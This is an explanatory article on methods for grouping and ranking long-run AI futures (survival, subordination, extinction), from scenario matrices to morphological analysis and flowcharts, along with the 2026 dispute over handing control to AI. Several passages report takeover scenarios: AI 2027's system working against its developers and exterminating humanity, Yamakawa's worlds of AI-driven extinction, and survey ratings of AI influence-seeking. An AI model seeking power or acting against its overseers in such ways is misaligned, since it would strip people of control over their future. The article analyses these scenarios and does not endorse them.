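# Sorting long-run AI futures into a few scenarios, and ranking them by preference

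## What is being grouped and what is being ranked

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence often sort the long-run future into a handful of outcomes and ask which people would prefer. A common version has three outcomes. *Survival* means humans continue to exist and some humans keep final control over humanity's future. *Subordination* means humans continue to exist, but AI systems hold that control. *Extinction* means no humans remain, whether or not AI systems or other successors do. The practice of describing several possible futures comes from scenario planning, which military strategists developed in the 1950s, and the idea of ranking them comes from decision theory, the formal study of preference and choice.

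In the simplest form of the exercise, a person ranks the three outcomes. Most people can do this in a few seconds. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports an answer of this kind from a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that permanent rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome", but still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. So he ranks subordination above extinction and below something else, presumably a future in which humans stay in charge.

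Teslo's order is clear enough, but what he is ranking is much less clear. He describes the middle option as a "hopefully benevolent" AI, and he might have answered differently about an indifferent one. He also said that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrives, so his remark mixes what he wants with what he expects. We also can't tell from "much better" how large a risk of death he would accept to keep humans in control.

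### Trajectories, scenarios and outcome classes

A *trajectory* is one complete course that history could take from now on. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum et al., 2019) uses the word in nearly this sense, for civilisation's path over the whole period in which it could continue to exist. Two histories that differ only in the result of one election in 2090 are two trajectories. There are far too many trajectories to list, and nobody has preferences about them one by one.

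A *scenario* describes a path or an end state and stands for many similar trajectories. An *outcome class* is a set of trajectories that someone treats as one outcome. A story in which an engineered virus kills everyone in 2041 is a scenario. "Extinction" is an outcome class. It includes the virus story and every other history that ends without humans, such as one in which people live well for a thousand years and then the last generation has no children. This matters for ranking because people are asked about a class but probably picture a scenario when they answer. Teslo overheard people in San Francisco say that the disappearance of all humans would be acceptable if something better took their place. They were picturing extinction with *AI successors*, AI systems that continue civilisation after humans are gone. Someone who pictures mass death with no successors is judging a different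 scenario, even though both are called extinction.

Authors draw the boundaries between classes differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, included a question on the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording combines extinction and the worst kinds of subordination, which the three-way grouping puts in separate classes.

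*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides outcomes differently, describing the state of the world by biological survival (S), civilisational capacity (C), and meaningful human agency (H). Permanent loss of any one of these is an endpoint, and the endpoints can overlap. The three-way grouping of futures uses S and H but not C. It therefore counts a few thousand people farming among ruins, with no AI left to rule them, as survival, though few people who rank "survival" first have that in mind.

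As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives. The key word in the definition of subordination is "final". People often delegate decisions, and on Sienicki and Sienicki's account they remain in charge as long as they have a realistic way to challenge the arrangement, revise it or take the decisions back. Permanent disempowerment begins when they lose the means to do so for good. This need not involve cruelty or force. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibilities that humans lose control gradually or suddenly, by consent or under coercion, and even that they benefit from the change.

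Most discussions of these outcomes involve *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, because such a system is the most likely to take final control or be given it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that more limited systems could also become hard to control if people deployed them widely enough. Another standard term is *existential catastrophe*, an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition already included both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and its survival with most of its potential permanently lost. Existential catastrophes don't correspond to any one of the three groups. The farmers in the ruins, for example, are in the survival class, but they have suffered an existential catastrophe if recovery is impossible. Whether extinction with AI successors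 qualifies is disputed. Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction as existential on the assumption that it also ends humanity's prospects, and they accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to revise the classification.

### What will happen, how, and whether it would be good

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability attached, but a scenario need not make any such claim. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, an early statement of the method, states that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". It recommends plausibility but warns analysts against considering only the most probable cases, because history tends to produce sequences of events that observers find implausible even in retrospect. Some practitioners do attach probabilities to scenarios, but these describe uncertainty about which trajectory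 will occur and are not part of the outcome. For example, someone may put the chance of extinction at 90 per cent, but the trajectory that occurs will either contain humans or not.

Many paths, or sequences of events, can lead to the same end state. Humans might reach subordination through a referendum after thirty years of cautious trials, or through a coup that takes a week, and a person could reasonably rank the two far apart. The three-way grouping ignores this difference. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks), finds that many hopeful accounts of the future also tend to describe the end state and skip the dangerous transition to it. The essay also separates visions that specify a destination from visions that specify a "generator", meaning conditions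 or processes that should produce good results without fixing what those results are. Survival, as defined above, is closer to a generator because it fixes who decides but not what they decide, so it is odd to rank it against extinction, which leaves nothing about human life open.

A future's likelihood is also separate from its desirability, but people can confuse the two when they argue. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. On whether AI is humanity's protector or its successor, it finds opposing forecasts bound up with opposing evaluations. The claim that machines could carry life beyond Earth, where fragile human bodies cannot go, is a prediction, and it does not settle whether that would be a good way for the human story to continue. The same confusion occurs in corporate planning. Drawing on more than 100 projects, Millett (2009)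 observed in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that executives gravitate towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which typically reflect company culture and wishful thinking.

A rough way to tell a preference ranking from a plan is to check whether it should change when an outcome becomes impossible. If a person learned tomorrow that survival was impossible, she should change her plans but still think survival would have been the best outcome.

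### Preferences, orders and lotteries

A person prefers one outcome to another if she judges, taking into account everything she cares about, that she would rather it happened. Economists often define preference through choice instead, saying that a person prefers A to B if she takes A when she could have either. No individual will ever face a choice between human survival and extinction, so for long-run futures the choice is imaginary and we have to rely mostly on judgement. A person may also be indifferent between two outcomes, or find them *incomparable*, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good.

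An *ordinal* ranking gives only the order. Suppose someone ranks survival first, subordination second and extinction last. Either 3, 2, 1 or 1000, 999, 0 can record that order, because the gaps between the numbers mean nothing. A *cardinal* ranking also shows how large the differences between the outcomes are.

Decision theorists measure the gaps with lotteries. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. Give extinction the value 0 and survival the value 1. Now offer Ana subordination for certain, or a lottery with probability *p* of survival and 1 − *p* of extinction, and adjust *p* until she cannot choose between them. If she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, then

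value of subordination = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Say Ana's answer is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.10. Ana thinks life under AI rule is nearly as good as survival, while Ben thinks it is nearly as bad as extinction. Suppose a plan avoids subordination but gives a 60 per cent chance of survival and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. Ana would consider the plan reckless and Ben would readily accept it, even though they rank the outcomes in the same order.

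Real decisions are all between lotteries. No government or company can select "survival", but it can shift the probabilities by passing a law or training a model. An ordinal ranking settles the choice between two actions only when one of them offers at least as high a chance of survival and no higher a chance of extinction than the other. Many of the hard proposals about AI plausibly raise both chances, and the ranking alone can't determine whether to adopt them.

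### From war plans to the fate of the species

Herman Kahn and his colleagues began to use scenarios for planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute working for the US Air Force. Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to Millett, this persuaded the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many outcomes, some desirable and some not. Each scenario resembled the synopsis of a play, and Kahn stressed that none was a prediction. He became known to the public through *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute by the time of the second book.

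Two corporate planners sought out Kahn: Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell. Wilson's team produced four futures for the American consumer market up to 1980 and gave them intuitive probabilities. Wack's team produced two futures for international oil up to 2000 but gave them no probabilities, since Wack thought that numbers would make the scenarios look like the statistical forecasts he wanted managers to stop relying on. His work made the method famous in 1972. Millett points out that both men also changed the meaning of "scenario" from Kahn's sequence of events to a future state, regardless of the steps that led to it. "Extinction" and "subordination" are scenarios in this later sense, because they name outcomes without describing how they come about.

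Later scenarios extended the time horizon from decades to the whole future. Bostrom proposed four broad possibilities, which EA Forum's *Long-term future* summarises as premature extinction, a technological plateau, recurrent collapse, and a "posthuman" condition so advanced that it would be nearly unrecognisable. None of the four involves AI by definition. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve scenarios for the world after superintelligent AI, many of which differ mainly in who rules whom.

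Shell could not choose the world oil price. Its planners wanted managers to be ready for every scenario, and the managers' preferences among them mattered little. Practitioners in that tradition advised treating all scenarios as equally likely so that managers would plan for each one. The readers of AI scenarios, however, include the people building the systems and the governments that could stop them, so a ranking can affect what happens.

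### The argument over handover in 2026

By late 2026 this had become a public dispute about "handover", the idea that humanity will, or should, cede control of its future to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, citing unnamed sources, that executives at other companies were objecting to a view common inside the AI company Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had stated his preference in a post, writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He separately gave a forecast in the same post, which is quoted at more length in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, saying that a future of greater human agency was possible but probably required the industry to leave its "default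 path".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding the view. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, he wrote that the old argument against autocracy applies "word for word against governance by AI". He also complained that people confuse governance by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills cites an interview in which he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and notes his view that in many other cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. The evidence here for what Anthropic's staff believe is anonymous testimony, whereas Amodei's rejection of AI government is on the record. Much of the remaining dispute is about where subordination starts. A city full of self-driving cars is not subordinate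 if its council can still take them off the road, but it is harder to say that of a society that has handed over thousands of such decisions and forgotten how to make them.

The label "handover" also covers a range of outcomes. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, lists five versions, including "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". Someone might welcome one of the last two and dread the other.

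In his December 2026 blog post *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that every alternative to handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. That exception is an action, so it has no place of its own in a list of outcomes, although its supporters hope it leads to survival. Mowshowitz may well rank the three outcomes in the same order as the laboratory employee who spoke to Teslo, but the employee believes that nobody can stop superintelligence any more, while Mowshowitz still treats not building it as a plan.

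## How scenario methods reduce many futures to a few

Planners have developed systematic ways to reduce an unmanageable number of futures to a handful. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) count more than two dozen techniques in *The current state of scenario development*. Writers on AI have used at least three of these approaches, the two-axis matrix, morphological analysis and the branching flowchart. A fourth, scenario discovery, comes from computer simulation. All four require someone to decide which differences between futures to ignore, though it isn't always obvious at which step this happens.

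### The two-axis matrix

The matrix belongs to the "intuitive logics" tradition, which grew out of the corporate planning of Wack and Wilson. It starts from a question an organisation faces, a time horizon, and a list of forces that could affect the answer. A group rates each force for importance and uncertainty, picks two that score high on both, and describes two opposite extremes for each. Crossing the two axes gives four quadrants. Someone then writes a story for each quadrant, and the group discusses how its plans would fare in each.

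*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses a natural pair of axes. The first is whether automated AI research drives rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off. The second is whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI.

Neither axis measures human control, so the fast, centralised quadrant could contain worlds where one laboratory controls a superintelligence, where the superintelligence controls the laboratory, or where no humans are left. The author of the story has to pick one, and readers who see only the finished matrix may think her choice follows from "fast and centralised". The axes can also be correlated. If rapid progress tends to concentrate AI in one place, the story for the fast, decentralised quadrant will be strained, because it describes something that would rarely happen. A different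 pair of axes would also have produced four quite different stories. *Scenario discovery* (2025), a set of lecture notes, mentions the common complaint that traditional scenarios look arbitrary or biased.

A matrix still works well for a management team that has a day and has only been thinking about one future, because four stories are easy to remember and argue about. For that purpose, it doesn't much matter that another group would have picked other axes.

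Survival, subordination and extinction also fit on a two-by-two matrix, with one axis for whether humans are alive and the other for whether they keep final control. Humans cannot keep control if they are extinct, so one quadrant is impossible, and the other three are the three outcomes.

### Morphological analysis

A matrix becomes hard to draw with more than two axes. Morphological analysis replaces it with a table of any size. The analyst lists the dimensions along which futures can differ and the values each dimension can take. A combination consists of one value from every dimension. She then checks the values in pairs and rules out every combination containing a pair that can't occur together. Finally, she clusters the remaining combinations and writes a scenario for each cluster.

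Checking pairs of values takes much less work than checking every full combination. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, calculate that four dimensions with four values each produce 256 combinations but only 96 pairs to judge. Each pair the analyst rules out eliminates the 16 combinations that contain it.

The method's main attraction is that it can turn up combinations nobody had thought of. But pairwise checks miss contradictions among three values, as when Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Cem, and Cem is taller than Ann. A more common problem is that analysts strike out pairs that are consistent but unlikely or inconvenient.

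A related technique, cross-impact balance analysis, replaces the yes/no judgement with a graded one. Experts rate how strongly each state of affairs promotes or hinders each of the others, and an algorithm looks for consistent combinations. Expert panels are expensive, so Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, proposes simulating the panel with an AI model. The simulated experts agree on the dimensions, the states and their interactions, and the analysis then generates consistent pathways and subjects them to random shocks. Ross developed the method for subjects such as the transition to net-zero emissions. Simulated panels could make scenario work much cheaper, but agreement among experts simulated by a single model is probably weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

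### From eight combinations to three outcomes

The three-way grouping is small enough to work through by hand. Three yes/no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations: whether anyone builds superintelligence, whether humans are alive, and whether humans keep final control.

| | Superintelligence built? | Humans alive? | Humans in final control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | survival |
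| 2 | yes | yes | no | subordination |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | struck out: contradiction |
| 4 | yes | no | no | extinction |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | survival |
| 6 | no | yes | no | struck out: assumption |
| 7 | no | no | yes | struck out: contradiction |
| 8 | no | no | no | extinction |

We can rule out combinations 3 and 7 because humans cannot be in control if they are extinct. We can also rule out combination 6 if we think that only a superintelligence could take final control away from living humans. That leaves five combinations. Finally, we merge those that differ only on the first question, whether anyone built superintelligence. Combinations 1 and 5 become survival, 4 and 8 become extinction, and 2 alone becomes subordination.

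Combination 6 is logically consistent, so striking it out rests on an assumption about how the world works. Some writers would reject that assumption, since people might gradually lose control to systems well short of superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki's warning about widely deployed but limited systems suggests this possibility. Anyone who takes it seriously should keep combination 6 and count it as subordination, giving that class two combinations like the others.

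The deletion isn't needed to get three outcomes, because the second and third questions produce them without the first. It narrows "subordination" to mean only rule by superintelligence. A reader who sees only the final list of three can't tell whether the author made this restriction.

Merging also loses information. Survival now includes both a world that built superintelligence and kept it under control and a world that never built it. Mowshowitz, who favours not building it, would see a great difference between these worlds, but the three-way grouping doesn't separate them. The number of combinations in each group (two, one and two) has no bearing on the group's probability. Splitting combination 2 by the type of AI in charge would give subordination more entries without making it more likely.

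### Fifteen million combinations

Kilian and his co-authors, who worked at the US National Intelligence University, applied morphological analysis on a much larger scale. They chose 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, including how general AI systems become and how quickly they improve. Three concern competition and risk, and five concern control, including technical safety methods, governance, and who builds the first advanced system. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. The text gives a total of 47 conditions, but the table of results has 46, and 46 is also the number that matches the calculation:

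4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

The number of dimensions was a choice. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a call for participants in the project, describes a version with 13 dimensions and 43 conditions.

Fifteen million combinations were too many to judge, so the researchers asked people to rate each condition separately for likelihood and for impact on society and security. They approached AI companies, universities, risk analysts, and online forums about AI alignment. The respondents, who ranged from specialists to people with basic knowledge, returned 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many found harder to assess. On a scale from 0 to 1, a fast takeoff, meaning a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours, or days, received the highest impact rating (0.88) but a likelihood of only 0.45. An AI arms race scored 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood,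 and influence-seeking by AI systems scored 0.84 for impact and 0.65 for likelihood.

Kilian and colleagues then paired the conditions and averaged their ratings. For example, human-level general AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a "competitive" takeoff had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. These likelihoods are best read as a rough index of what respondents found plausible. If they were probabilities, the chance of both conditions occurring would be at most 0.51, the smaller of the two figures. Respondents also rated each condition within a dimension separately, so the ratings don't have to add up to 1. Those for the four levels of AI capability add up to 2.06. The researchers describe the work as exploratory and say they did not aim to predict any particular path.

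After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, the researchers had 1,120 left. They sorted these with k-means, an algorithm that groups data points lying close together into however many clusters the user asks for. They settled on four and wrote a future for each:

- *Balancing Act* has slow progress, national isolation and decentralised AI, with advanced systems more than forty years away.
- *Accelerating Change* has several competing blocs and powerful technology monopolies, with change outpacing institutions.
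- *Shadow Intelligent Networks* has no single powerful system, and the danger comes from large networks of interacting AI agents.
- *Emergence* has an arms race and a fast, centralised takeoff outside the West before 2042. The researchers describe it as somewhat unlikely but very high in impact.

The clustering is somewhat suspect because two pairs can have similar scores for impact and likelihood without belonging in the same scenario, and an algorithm that works from scores cannot detect this. This may be why *Accelerating Change* combines intense geopolitical competition with fairly strong safety standards and governance. The researchers acknowledge that some of its conditions are less intuitive, but they welcome the unusual combinations, and finding these is a legitimate use of the method.

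None of the 14 dimensions covers whether humans survive or who ends up with final control. *Emergence* looks the most likely of the four to end in extinction, but it could also end with one government controlling a superintelligence, which would count as survival. The study classifies paths, so its four futures don't match the three outcomes directly.

### Scenarios for policymakers

The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis, though with fewer dimensions and more discussion. The Centre says its team began with 25 factors that could change important policy decisions, then cut them to nine by setting aside those that were mainly causes or effects of the others. The team turned each of the nine into a yes/no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China,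 sign a binding agreement to restrict dangerous models. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

The team then struck out combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it dropped an arms race without automated AI research because it reasoned that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. That is an empirical judgement, like striking out combination 6 in the small example. The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, "not because it is unlikely". Any given pair of answers appears in 128 of the 512 combinations, so this one decision covered a quarter of the table.

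The team used what was left to put together about ten typical stories, a number it thought readers could handle. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on drafts. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after the feedback it added a second ending, a long standoff between rival powers. The published version has five scenarios, *Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Takeoff*, with two endings each. The Centre considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each path rather than concentrate on the most probable one.

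The three-way grouping hides much of this variety. In one ending of *Plateau*, cheap and useful AI spreads widely after an investment slump. In the other, criminals use open models for a wave of cyberattacks. In *Silicon blackmail*, an ending of *Big AI*, a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. All three endings count as survival because some humans keep final control. European officials, the kind of readers the Centre had in mind, would have good reason to prepare for them differently.

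### Branching flowcharts

A flowchart starts from the present and leads through a series of questions, usually with yes/no answers, to a set of end states. Its author has to choose the questions, their order, and where each answer leads. The order can exclude some of the contradictory combinations that morphological analysis would delete. For example, if the first question is whether humans are alive and "no" leads straight to extinction, the question of who has control comes up only if humans survive, so no end state combines extinction with human control.

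The Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa published a flowchart of this kind in 2023. It has six main questions about superintelligence and another, numbered 0, about all other dangers.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is superintelligence technically feasible? | go to 2 | go to 0 |
| 2. Can people stop the race to develop it? | go to 0 | go to 3 |
| 3. Can people keep it under control? | go to 0 | go to 4 |
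| 4. Is it benevolent towards life on Earth? | go to 5 | world B |
| 5. Does it try to reduce suffering by reducing life? | go to 6 | world C |
| 6. Does it take on the role of life's saviour? | world D | world E |
| 0. Can people control the other risks? | world A | world B |

World A broadly continues the status quo. World B covers disasters, from ecological collapse to an AI that eliminates humanity. In world C, a benevolent superintelligence looks after humans and other life and keeps the peace. In world D, the superintelligence guides humanity towards a gentle extinction and continues at a minimal level to keep suffering low. In world E, all life ends, including the AI systems, which Yamakawa counts as alive. He considers A and C relatively desirable for humanity.

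Most of these worlds fit the three-way grouping. World A is survival, World C is subordination, and Worlds D and E are extinction, with AI successors in D but not in E. World B fits less well because some of its disasters could leave survivors. Like the worked example, World A combines futures in which people never build superintelligence with futures in which they build it and keep it under control.

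A is also the chart's starting point, and the only world that can turn into another. Yamakawa thinks people might extend their control over superintelligence but would find it hard to keep permanently, and he treats a "yes" to question 3 as valid only while control lasts. A therefore describes a present state that people have to keep renewing, while the other four worlds are end states. Someone who ranks A against C is comparing a temporary condition with a permanent one unless she specifies that A lasts.

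The flowchart also has no separate branch for a society that could keep control but decides to hand it over, the possibility at the centre of the 2026 dispute about handover. This is because Question 3 is about whether people *can* keep control. Changing "can" to "do" would separate this society from those that keep control, but it would put voluntary handover and violent takeover on the same branch. Flowcharts often have this problem because each question has to reduce a matter of degree, or several separate matters, to one fork.

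Trees can sort risks as well as futures. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, uses a decision tree to divide them into six types of risk, which it presents as exhaustive. The first type covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible, and the other five depend on what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. Even a complete classification of risks would not cover every future, because it would leave out those in which AI does no harm.

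The simplest kind of flowchart has a single fork. *AI 2027*, a detailed story that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company until its researchers find evidence that their best AI system is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company and the US government press on, and AI systems eventually exterminate humanity and succeed it. In the "slowdown" ending, they fall back on systems that they can understand better, and humanity survives, with a small committee in control of superintelligence. Neither ending leaves humans in lasting subordination to AI, although in the race ending AI systems effectively run things for a time while people still live well.

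A single fork lets an author spend many pages on how each step leads to the next, and readers can see exactly which decision separates the two outcomes. But they may conclude that these are the only two options. Unlike the Centre for Future Generations, the AI Futures Project said it was aiming for predictive accuracy. The two efforts are not independent, because the Centre for Future Generations lists two members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, among its experts. Any similarity between the two sets of scenarios is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

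### Scenario discovery

In the methods above, people choose the scenarios and then test a plan against them. Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert developed at RAND, reverses this order. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes the aim as finding sets of plausible conditions that may lead a policy to unacceptable results, so that decision-makers can hedge against them.

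In the procedure that Lempert (2020) sets out, analysts start with a simulation model, a proposed policy, and a range of values for everything uncertain. They run the model over many plausible futures and record whether the policy meets its goals in each run. Then they use a statistical algorithm to find simple clusters of runs and present these clusters as scenarios. Suppose a water company simulates its plan under several thousand combinations of rainfall, population and building costs. If most failures occur when population grows by more than 2 per cent a year and rainfall falls by more than a tenth, those conditions become the scenario "rapid growth in a drying climate", which nobody had to think of in advance.

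A cluster is usually a box, meaning a range of values for some of the uncertain factors. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, defines the three measures that analysts use to judge a box. Coverage and density are fractions:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures,

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box.

Interpretability is the number of factors that the box restricts, and fewer is better because people have to understand the result.

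These goals conflict. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench modelling software, has an example with 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. A box around all 882 has perfect coverage but a density of 89/882, or about 0.10. The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, shaves thin slices off the box to raise the density. One of the resulting boxes has a density of 1.0, so every run inside it is a case of interest. But its coverage is 0.51, so it misses about half of the 89, and it restricts six factors at once, which is hard to explain to a minister. The analyst has to choose among the boxes the algorithm produces, and may well prefer a looser one that restricts two or three factors and lets in some runs where the plan succeeds.

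Some weaknesses are technical. Kwakkel objects that the standard algorithm mainly optimizes for density and leaves the analyst to deal with the other two goals afterwards. The sides of a box are also parallel to the axes, but the real boundary between success and failure may be diagonal, for instance when a plan can tolerate high costs or slow growth but not much of both. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* proposes standard tests for such problems, because earlier comparisons of algorithms were ad hoc and hard to reproduce.

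Dependence on a model is a more serious problem for long-run AI futures. Engineers have decades of data on rainfall and reservoirs, but it's hard to see what model could deserve similar trust about whether humans keep control of superintelligence. Anything missing from the model will also be missing from the scenarios, however many times analysts run it. For now, scenario discovery is more useful to this subject as an example of how to define a scenario. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe such scenarios as sets of future states in which proposed policies fail to meet their goals. Under this definition, what counts as a scenario depends on the policy. If the water company builds a larger reservoir, "rapid growth in a drying climate" may no longer be a scenario, even though the weather and the population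 haven't changed.

### What a stress test can leave out

Planners can test a policy against a few demanding scenarios, much as an engineer checks a bridge against the heaviest lorries and strongest winds she can reasonably expect, without listing everything that might cross it. They usually learn little from a future in which the plan succeeds, and if it fails for the same reason in two futures, they need only one of them. The box with a density of 1.0 excludes, by design, all 793 runs that are not of interest. It also leaves out 44 of the 89 cases of interest, which is a real loss, but an analyst might accept it for the sake of clarity or add a second box to cover the missing cases. Choosing a policy that works across the resulting scenarios is a further problem.

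Steinmann (2024) describes the challenge as finding a set of scenarios that comprehensively summarises the *decision-relevant* developments, with each scenario plausible and distinct from the others. Such a set can still omit most of what could happen. The Centre for Future Generations wanted its scenarios to be plausible, diverse starting points for policy discussion. It left out futures with harmless open-weight models, which makes sense for that purpose because a government that has prepared for misuse loses little if the misuse never happens.

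Ranking all possible futures, or dividing probability among them, requires classes that are exhaustive and exclusive, so that every future falls into exactly one. The three-way grouping aims at this, but the Centre's ten endings do not. A reader might rank *Licensed Utopia*, one of the endings of *Diplomacy*, first among the ten and still prefer a future that the Centre took off the list, in which powerful open models spread freely and nobody does much harm with them.

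## The main groupings of long-run AI outcomes

To sort every future into classes that don't overlap, one has to choose a question to sort by first. Writers on the long-run future have mostly asked how much of its potential humanity realises, what condition the world ends up in, what causes the outcome, or who rules. The three-way grouping combines the questions about the world's condition and who rules.

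### How humanity could lose its potential

Nick Bostrom's best-known grouping, from his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, covers only existential catastrophes. It depends on the idea of *technological maturity*, the point at which humanity has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. Bostrom distinguishes four ways of failing:

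- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse for good, collapse again and again, or level off.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is badly flawed and beyond repair. One of his examples is a world where machines replace people but have no conscious experience.
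- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Bostrom's classification of a disaster can therefore depend on when it happens. If an engineered virus kills everyone in 2041, long before humanity reaches maturity, that is human extinction. If humanity reaches maturity, prospers for ten thousand years and then wipes itself out in a war, that is subsequent ruination. Both count as extinction in the three-way grouping.

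Bostrom's earlier list of four broad possibilities included good futures as well as bad ones. His 2013 version treats recurrent collapse and the plateau as kinds of stagnation, and leaves out a posthuman future that goes well because it isn't a catastrophe. In *Immortality & A Galactic Future*, Yee compares the earlier list with later attempts.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), also sorts catastrophes, but by what remains afterwards. In *extinction*, no humans remain. In an *unrecoverable collapse*, humans remain but have lost civilisation and can't rebuild it. In an *unrecoverable dystopia*, civilisation remains but is locked into a terrible form. Ord divides dystopias further by whether nobody wants them, a small group imposes them on everyone else, or most people want them. He would count a society that gave up technology for ever as a catastrophe even if everyone in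 it liked living that way, partly because a natural disaster that technology could have prevented would eventually destroy it.

Bostrom would class the few thousand farmers in the ruins as stagnation, and Ord would class them as collapse. The two differ more over police states. For Bostrom, a police state that permanently blocks technical progress is also stagnation, but one that first reaches technological maturity is a flawed realisation. Ord would call both dystopias. Neither author subdivides the futures that go well, so these groupings can't help someone choose between two good ones.

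### Curves of size and income

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* describes each future as a curve that plots some measure of civilisation against time, over as much as a trillion years. In *status quo* trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In *catastrophe* trajectories, one or more events significantly harm it. In *technological transformation* trajectories, a radical breakthrough puts it on a fundamentally different course, and in *astronomical* trajectories, it expands beyond Earth.

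The vertical axis has no label because ethical theories disagree about what to measure. Total wellbeing matters in some theories, and the average or the wellbeing of the worst off matters in others. In some, a growing population is bad if it adds enough suffering. A rising curve therefore shows that civilisation is getting bigger, which may or may not be an improvement.

The authors think that scenarios outside the four classes are unlikely, but the classes overlap. A technological breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe, or to settlements around other stars. The status quo class is also vague, because "continuing as now" could refer to the present state of civilisation, to its present rate of change, or to the way that rate is itself changing. The difference hardly matters over a few decades, but it does over a million years. A population that kept adding 70 million people a year, roughly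 today's figure, would pass 70 trillion in that time, and few people would call that the status quo.

This classification has no separate class for human subordination to AI. A civilisation under AI rule would count as a technological transformation, and perhaps also as a catastrophe. Human civilisation could even continue after human extinction, because the authors use "human civilization" for any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by machines that humans built.

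*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article by Wynne and Derr for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, contains a set of curves with a much shorter time horizon, which became widely known in 2025. It charts American income per head from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 along four paths. On the trend path, income keeps growing at its historical rate of about 1.9 per cent a year. On the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which by simple compounding would leave income in 2050 about 3 per cent above trend. The third is a benign "singularity", in which machines that surpass human intelligence learn to produce everything and end scarcity, and income rises steeply. The fourth is a malign singularity, in which the machines turn on humanity and income falls to zero.

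Reports on the Dallas Fed chart differ on how many AI futures it shows. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, counts three scenarios, while Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* gives three in its headline and four in its text. The counts differ because the trend path can be read as a baseline rather than a future.

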